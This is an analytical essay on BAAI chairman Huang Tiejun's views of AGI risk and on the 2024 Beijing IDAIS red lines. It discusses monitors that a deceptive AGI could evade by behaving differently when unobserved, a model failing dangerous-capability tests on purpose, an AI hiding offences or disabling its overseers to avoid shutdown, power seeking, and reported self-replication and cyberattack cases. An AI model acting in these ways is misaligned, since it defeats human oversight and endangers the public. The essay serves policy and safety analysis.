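Liu and colleagues wanted developers to make models interpretable and to standardise their design, training, data and safety guarantees. Because a network's values are hard to inspect, they also proposed explicit limits on its actions. A monitor would track the system's behaviour over time and interrupt it if it departed from acceptable values. But the monitor would rely on behaviour, which they had called unreliable evidence in the same paper. It could catch a clumsy system, or one that had not anticipated being monitored.

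They also wanted people to choose an AGI's motives in advance, and took four methods for doing so from Bostrom. Direct specification means writing down rules or goals, which is hard to get right. A machine told to make people smile, for example, could do so by stimulating their facial muscles. Domesticity means limiting the machine's ambitions. Augmentation means starting with a system whose motives are acceptable and making it more intelligent, though its motives may change in the process. Indirect normativity means giving the machine a procedure for working out what is right instead of a finished list of rules or goals.

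Their discussion of human values is confused. They called evolutionary algorithms, which generate many candidate rules at random and keep the ones that score best, a feasible way to instil values. Then they wrote that reproducing the result of millions of years of evolution would be extremely difficult, and that only whole-brain emulation, which scans and simulates an entire brain, could do it. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* criticises this passage as a loose series of related thoughts. It also points out that they recommend developing humanlike consciousness in one place and treat consciousness as a danger in another.

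If only a copied brain can hold human values, as the passage on emulation suggests, then Huang's older plan to copy the brain is a safety measure as well as a route to AGI, and BAAI was moving away from it. The paper does not discuss another possibility, that large models may pick up some human values from the enormous amount of human writing they learn from, much of it about right and wrong. But a model could describe human values accurately without holding them.

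The paper's best-known line abroad is its warning that if AI's intelligence explodes, "the default result will inevitably be catastrophic". Wasil and Durgin (2024), in *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance*, quoted it as evidence that Chinese experts worry about extreme risks. That is a fair use of the line, but Liu and colleagues wanted humanity to design a controlled explosion, not avoid one. They also wanted AGI to serve people passively and not learn on its own initiative, which seems to rule out an intelligence explosion of any kind.

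### "That doesn't mean people can't manage AI"

Huang discussed the problem publicly on 10 June 2023, at an AI safety forum during BAAI's annual conference. Concordia AI, a Beijing social enterprise that co-hosted the forum, summarised his talk in its newsletter *AI Safety in China #1*. According to the summary, he spoke about how hard it would be for people to control something more intelligent than themselves, and argued that they know too little about building safe AI to close the discussion.

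Huang listed speed and sharp sensors as a machine's advantages in 2015, but in other remarks he later treated them as reasons for concern. It scared him that AI also learns almost everything, and in 2023 he pointed out that language models already had more general knowledge than any one person.

Some speakers at the conference had more definite views. Yann LeCun said that people could keep future systems controllable by setting their goals through well-designed cost functions, which score how desirable each outcome is. Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of deep learning, was nervous. Synced's *Forefront Dialogues With AI Luminaries Sam Altman, Yann LeCun, and Geoffrey Hinton* (2023) quotes him as saying that he knew of no case in which less intelligent things controlled much more intelligent ones.

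Huang was more hopeful the same month, when he told Science and Technology Daily that managing AI was a big challenge but "that doesn't mean people can't manage AI." He said people and AI are both "unpredictable intelligent systems", and that societies already govern people through ethics, laws and regulations. This is compatible with his talk at the forum, since people may lack a method today and still find one later.

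The comparison is right about unpredictability. Courts and employers do not need to know what someone will do next. They need to notice serious wrongdoing and respond to it. In the simplest model of deterrence, a penalty works on a calculating offender when

p × F > G

where p is the chance of being caught, F is the cost of the penalty to the offender, and G is the gain from the offence. If p is one in two, the penalty must exceed twice the gain. If p is one in a hundred, it must exceed a hundred times the gain.

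The 2021 paper gives a reason to expect p to fall as AI becomes more capable, because an AGI could behave differently when it is not being observed. F is also uncertain. Prison and fines work on people because they want freedom and money, and an AI might want neither. It might want to avoid being shut down, but then the threat of shutdown would give it a reason to hide its offences or disable the people watching it. Human law also depends on most people obeying out of habit and conscience, without calculation. For an AGI to obey in the same way, it would need human values, and how to give it those values is still an unsolved problem.

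Huang could reply that law already governs organisations that know and can do far more than any individual. Audits, competitors, courts and the consciences of employees restrain large companies. But the employees and auditors are people, so the comparison works better for the companies that build AI, whose managers fear fines and prison, than for a superhuman system acting by itself.

It also works better for slow harms than for sudden ones. Huang distinguished dangers that people recognise at once, such as the first atomic bomb, from dangers that build up unnoticed, such as pollution from chemical fertiliser. He put the large volume of low-quality AI text in the second group. Societies can measure that kind of damage and revise their rules. If people suddenly lost control of a superhuman AI, they might have no chance to revise anything.

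### From a pause to stronger shields

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, called in an open letter for AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Huang signed it, according to *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*. In June he presented Wudao 3.0, a family of models that BAAI released as open source. Its main language models had 7 and 33 billion parameters and were much less powerful than GPT-4, so the release did not conflict with the letter, and the pause would have had little effect on BAAI.

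In mid-2025 Huang claimed that the letter was why OpenAI had still not released GPT-5. This is implausible, because OpenAI had released several major models in the meantime, including o1, which started the move to models that reason at length before answering.

In the same interview, Huang gave a different answer to the problem of risk. Asked whether advancing AI and making it safe were contradictory aims, he said that people should build stronger shields rather than blunt a spear because it is too sharp. The reply plays on the Chinese word for "contradiction", 矛盾, whose two characters mean spear and shield. The word comes from an old story about a merchant who claimed that his spear could pierce anything and his shield could stop anything.

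Huang gave no sign that he had changed his mind about the pause. The two positions are compatible if the pause is used to work on the shield, and the letter called for laboratories to spend the six months developing shared safety rules. Still, his emphasis had shifted from slowing AI to developing defences faster.

The image of a shield suits protection against people who misuse AI, because defenders can use the same models as attackers to find and repair software weaknesses first. It fits loss of control less well, because there developers need defences against the system they are building. If they use AI to monitor AI, they must first know that the monitor is reliable, and the 2021 paper explains why good behaviour in tests may not show that. The shield also has to be ready before the more powerful AI it guards against, which is a practical argument for sometimes slowing down.

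Huang called for as much investment in dealing with AGI's risks as in developing it, but doubted that this would happen. He also had high hopes for AGI. He described its core mission as guarding and expanding human civilisation, and imagined it helping with climate change and spreading into space while people watched over the Earth.

### Parents, children and electricity in 2026

At BAAI's conference in June 2026, Huang talked more about living with AI than about controlling it. Asked about self-improving AI, he told 智东西 it was "可行但不可控" (feasible but not controllable). He thought consciousness in the narrow human sense had not appeared, though AI already behaved in ways that resemble it. According to the 2021 paper, the combination of consciousness and self-improvement made AGI dangerous, so by that reasoning the danger had come closer. But Huang did not want to exaggerate the danger. He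 said that AI needs electricity and people need food, and that the two might coexist rationally.

Conflict between people and AI is less likely if they have different needs, but it is still possible. Power stations and data centres take up land and water that farms could use, and the more electricity an AI needs, the more it has to gain from taking that land and water. Most wild animals eat different food from people, yet people have destroyed many of their habitats. Rational coexistence would require AI to care about people, or to gain more from cooperating with them than from displacing them.

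任 (2026), in *智源黄铁军：人类与AI就是父母与孩子的关系*, reported that Huang compared people and AI to parents and children at the conference. The comparison suggests that he was relying on AI to care about people. Parents have little control over adult children, but most children who become stronger than their parents do not turn against them, because their parents shaped what they cared about when they were young. However, human children are born able to form attachments, and Liu and colleagues thought this kind of inheritance was nearly impossible to reproduce in a machine. The comparison does not explain how developers could bring about a similarly good outcome with AI.

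### BAAI's record on safety research

*What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* says that BAAI has not been a major producer of safety research, and that Huang's position does not seem to match how the institute spends its resources. If the answer to risk is stronger shields, BAAI might be expected to build some. The newsletter contrasts BAAI with Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute that has done much of China's best work on testing models for dangerous capabilities. It gives no count of papers or budgets to support the comparison. The criticism is still awkward for BAAI, because its stated purpose is to do what universities cannot and companies will not, and companies have too little reason to fund safety research.

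BAAI has done some work relevant to safety. FlagEval, the testing platform Huang presented in 2023, contained 84,433 questions from 22 datasets and scored models on accuracy, efficiency and robustness. Robustness matters for safety, though a robust model can still deceive people or help someone make a weapon. At a conference in June 2026, BAAI released an AI agent that identifies harmful proteins and presented progress on its drug-discovery model. Presenting the two together comes close to what Huang had recommended, because tools for designing useful molecules can also help people design dangerous ones.

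Chinese safety research has grown beyond BAAI. Concordia AI surveyed Chinese papers and found more attention to testing whether models seek power or can help with chemical or biological weapons. Work on interpreting the most advanced models appeared more limited than other safety work, although interpretability was among the first remedies Huang and his co-authors proposed in 2021.

BAAI has been more active in bringing people together. In 2019 it published the Beijing AI Principles, which encouraged research into the risks of AGI and superintelligence, and in 2023 it devoted a full day of its conference to safety. It also initiated a closed-door meeting of Chinese and Western scientists in Beijing in March 2024, according to Tsinghua AIR's *Hinton, Bengio, Zhang Ya-Qin, and Others Sign Consensus* (2024), and the participants agreed on a list of red lines for AI.

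## The 2024 Beijing statement on AI red lines and Huang's part in it

The Beijing meeting of March 2024 was the second of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), where Chinese and Western scientists talk in private and then publish a joint statement. Four scientists started the series: Yoshua Bengio of Montreal, a pioneer of deep learning; Andrew Yao, a computing theorist at Tsinghua University; Stuart Russell of Berkeley, co-author of the standard AI textbook; and Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of the search company Baidu who led AIR, an AI institute at Tsinghua. According to AIR, the first meeting brought together more than 20 experts on 18–20 October 2023 at Ditchley Park, a country house near Oxford.

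The Ditchley signatories already wanted red lines. They wrote that if an AI system crossed one, people should immediately shut down the system and every copy of it. The Beijing meeting listed specific red lines, which the Ditchley signatories had not done.

### BAAI as host

The Safe AI Forum, which organises IDAIS, held the meeting with BAAI on 10 and 11 March at a hotel beside Beijing's Summer Palace. Zhang Hongjiang, BAAI's founding chairman, chaired it with Bengio, and more than 30 experts took part, according to Tsinghua AIR. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #13* puts the number of signatories at 24. They included Geoffrey Hinton, the former vice foreign minister Fu Ying, the chief executive of the Chinese AI company Zhipu and the head of research at ByteDance, TikTok's owner. Nobody from OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic signed.

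Huang signed the statement. The organisers' list of signatories, *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, gives his titles as chairman of BAAI and professor at Peking University's School of Computer Science. Zhang Hongjiang and BAAI's director, Wang Zhongyuan, also signed, so three of the 24 signatories were from the host institute.

On the second day the scientists presented their proposal to senior Chinese officials and company heads. The organisers' announcement, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), describes the officials as enthusiastic but does not name them. It mentions Huang as a participant and quotes only Bengio, so it is unclear how much of the text Huang shaped.

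### The five red lines

IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) warned that unsafe AI may pose catastrophic or even existential risks "within our lifetimes". Its signatories proposed five limits and expected to add more.

One limit is that no system should "be able to" copy or improve itself unless people explicitly approve it and help. An AI agent would break this limit if it rented a server and installed a working copy of itself there without permission, or if it built a new system at least as capable as itself. The words "be able to" make the limit very strict, because a system that could copy itself breaks it even if it never does. Copying a model mostly means moving files and running commands, which a competent programming agent can do if it has access to its own files. Whether a system complies therefore depends partly on how well its developers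 restrict that access.

The limit on power seeking applies to actions rather than abilities. No system should act to "unduly increase its power and influence". An office assistant that took control of every computer in the company, so that nobody could switch it off, would clearly cross the line. Many cases are less clear, because an AI that runs a business well also gains influence, and the signatories did not define "unduly".

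The signatories ruled out systems that "substantially increase" anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or that breach the treaties banning biological and chemical weapons. A chatbot that enabled a few people with little training to design a dangerous virus would cross this line, while one that repeated a textbook's account of viruses would not. A test for this has to compare what people can do with the model to what similar people can do with books and a search engine. Even then, "substantially" is open to interpretation. For example, if a model raised a group's chance of success from one in 1,000 to one in 100, the chance would be ten times higher but still small.

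The limit on cyberattacks applies to systems that can carry out attacks by themselves and cause "serious financial losses or equivalent harm." An AI that could break into a hospital's network and shut it down on its own would cross the line. A chatbot that a criminal used to write part of an attack would not, although the damage might be the same. This limit is in tension with Huang's later call for stronger shields, since an AI that is good at finding weaknesses for defenders could probably also attack.

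Finally, no system should be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could or would cross the other lines. For example, a model might recognise a test of weapons knowledge and fail it on purpose. Lying to a customer about a refund would not count. Developers check the other lines largely through tests, so a model that can deceive its testers makes all those lines hard to enforce. Huang and his co-authors had described this problem in their 2021 paper on AGI risks.

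### Registration, proof and money

The signatories wanted governments to start registering AI models and training runs above certain thresholds of computing power or capability. National regulators would adopt common rules, and countries that failed an international audit of those rules would lose access to global markets for their AI. Developers drawn to a country by its lax rules would then lose customers abroad. But the threat would be weak unless the largest markets, above all the United States and China, were willing to carry it out.

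They put the burden of proof on developers, who would have to show through tests, numerical guarantees or mathematical proofs that their systems would not cross the lines. Tests alone can support only modest claims about rare failures. If a system passes n independent tests without failing, the usual statistical rule gives 95 per cent confidence that

failure rate < 3 / n, approximately

To show that a system fails less than once in a million uses, a developer would need about three million tests without a failure. Even those would prove little about a system that can tell when it is being tested.

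The signatories called for exchanges of scientists between countries. They also called for AI developers and government funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety, the same share the Ditchley signatories had asked for.

### What Huang committed himself to

By signing, Huang publicly accepted that loss of control could threaten humanity's existence and that governments should restrict AI to prevent it. His signature is weaker evidence that he agreed with every detail. Zhang Hongjiang, for example, signed calls in both 2023 and 2024 for a third of AI research spending to go to safety, but later in March 2024 he told a public panel that the share should be at least 10 or 15 per cent, according to Concordia AI. Huang himself has asked for more than a third, calling for as much investment in handling AI's risks as in developing it.

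The statement goes further on enforcement than Huang did in 2023, when he spoke of governing AI through ethics, laws and regulations but did not propose audits or the loss of market access. It leaves out other concerns of his, including machine consciousness and the slow damage from low-quality AI text, and does not call for the pause he had supported a year earlier.

He also did not have to give up his ambitions for AI. In 2015 he had listed self-improvement as one of the advantages of machines, and the statement permits it if people approve and take part. BAAI's practice of releasing models openly is harder to reconcile with the statement, because the signatories wanted governments to be able to stop dangerous models from spreading, and nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. BAAI's open models were too weak in 2024 for this to matter much, but it would matter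 if the institute reached its goal.

Huang did not sign the statements from Ditchley, from Venice in September 2024 or from Shanghai in July 2025, according to the full lists in IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*. The group met again in London in April 2026. Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) names the four founders as signatories but does not mention Huang, so it is unclear from this source whether he signed.

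BAAI had one signatory at Ditchley, three in Beijing, two in Venice and none in Shanghai, where Shanghai AI Laboratory was a host. I suspect Huang signed the Beijing statement partly because his institute hosted the meeting. That doesn't suggest he disagreed with the statement or later changed his mind. He had already signed the pause letter, where hosting played no part, and in June 2026 he still called self-improving AI uncontrollable.

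### Sincerity and audience

Some Western observers doubted that Chinese concern about AI was real. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI said in the Carnegie Council's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) that influential voices had portrayed China as indifferent to AI risks or unlikely to act on them. On that view, a statement with famous foreign signatories is mainly good publicity.

*What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* accepts part of this. It says that some Chinese experts plausibly talk about safety to place themselves among the world's "farsighted technical visionaries", especially if their interest is recent and shallow. But it argues that they are probably not mainly trying to fool foreigners, because most of the remarks it collects are in Chinese, and many come from speeches that were given to entirely Chinese audiences and never promoted in English.

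Other signatories of the Beijing statement also spoke to domestic audiences that month. Xue Lan, a Tsinghua professor who advises the government, told *China Newsweek* that countries had an obvious common interest in preventing loss of control, which could be a basis for global rules. Zhang Hongjiang said AI might lead to human extinction, on a panel held by The Intellectual, the outlet that interviewed Huang in 2026. A year later Huanqiu described the statement as a call to put a 紧箍咒 on AI. This is the spell in *Journey to the West* that tightens the Monkey King's headband to keep him obedient.

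These examples are good evidence against the idea that the warnings are meant only for foreigners. They are weaker evidence of sincerity, because people can also perform for an audience at home. Huang does well on the newsletter's test because he had been writing about dangerous machines for nine years. But signing was easy for him, since it bound neither him nor BAAI to do anything and did not put him at odds with his government. In February 2024, a month before the meeting, an official Chinese standards committee had advised AI providers to watch for deception, self-replication, self-modification, and misuse in cyberattacks or biological and chemical weapons (Ng, 2024, *AI Policy in China*). This advice covered most of the Beijing list, but not power seeking. Spending a third of BAAI's research budget on safety would have been much stronger evidence of sincerity, but BAAI's modest output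 of safety research does not suggest that it did so.

### The red lines by late 2026

The idea of red lines spread quickly among people who work on AI policy. Concordia AI cited the five lines at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024. In September, the Venice signatories asked developers to show that their systems would not cross them, in a text discussed in Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*. A year later, more than 200 prominent people, including ten Nobel laureates and scientists at leading American AI companies, backed a broader appeal for international red lines at the UN General Assembly, according to CGTN's *Scientists urge global AI 'red lines' as leaders gather at UN* (2025). CGTN is a Chinese state broadcaster, so officials in Beijing tolerated the appeal to at least some degree.

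The effect on policy is harder to establish. Zhang Ya-Qin said in *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024) that many governments, including China's, had used IDAIS statements as references in making policy, but he helped found the series and is not a neutral judge of it. In September 2024 the Chinese standards committee published a safety framework that discussed AI becoming uncontrollable, but the committee had raised similar dangers before the Beijing meeting. Its draft national standard of May 2024, written after the meeting, left out the long-term risks.

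BAAI and Peking University also helped launch the China AI Safety and Development Association in February 2025, according to Tsinghua I-AIIG. The association represents China in exchanges with foreign AI safety institutes. In 2026 President Xi Jinping called for countries to "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control," according to *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a collection of encouraging statements published by MIRI, an American non-profit that studies the dangers of superhuman AI. Xi named the danger that worried the Beijing signatories, but his call for better measures is much weaker than a ban on particular abilities.

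By late 2026 the American and Chinese governments had not adopted the Beijing list in any published agreement, but they had found some common ground on AI. In March 2024 China co-sponsored a non-binding American resolution at the UN that encouraged the testing of AI systems. That November Joe Biden and Xi agreed that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons, a red line that is not among the five on the Beijing list.

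Meanwhile, AI systems had approached or crossed some of the red lines. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used its Claude model to carry out most of a spying campaign with little human direction. People still chose the targets, so the attack was not fully autonomous. In April 2026 the IDAIS scientists wrote that leading AI systems could find and exploit weaknesses in every major operating system and web browser (text in Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害*, 2026).

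Models crossed the limit on replication sooner. In December 2024, nine months after the Beijing statement was signed, Xudong Pan and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai reported that two openly available models had made working copies of themselves, Meta's in 50 per cent of trials and Alibaba's in 90 per cent. The researchers had told the models to do it and given them access to their own files, so no system had escaped. But the signatories had set the limit at the ability to replicate, and they had wanted reliable tests in place before any system came close to it.
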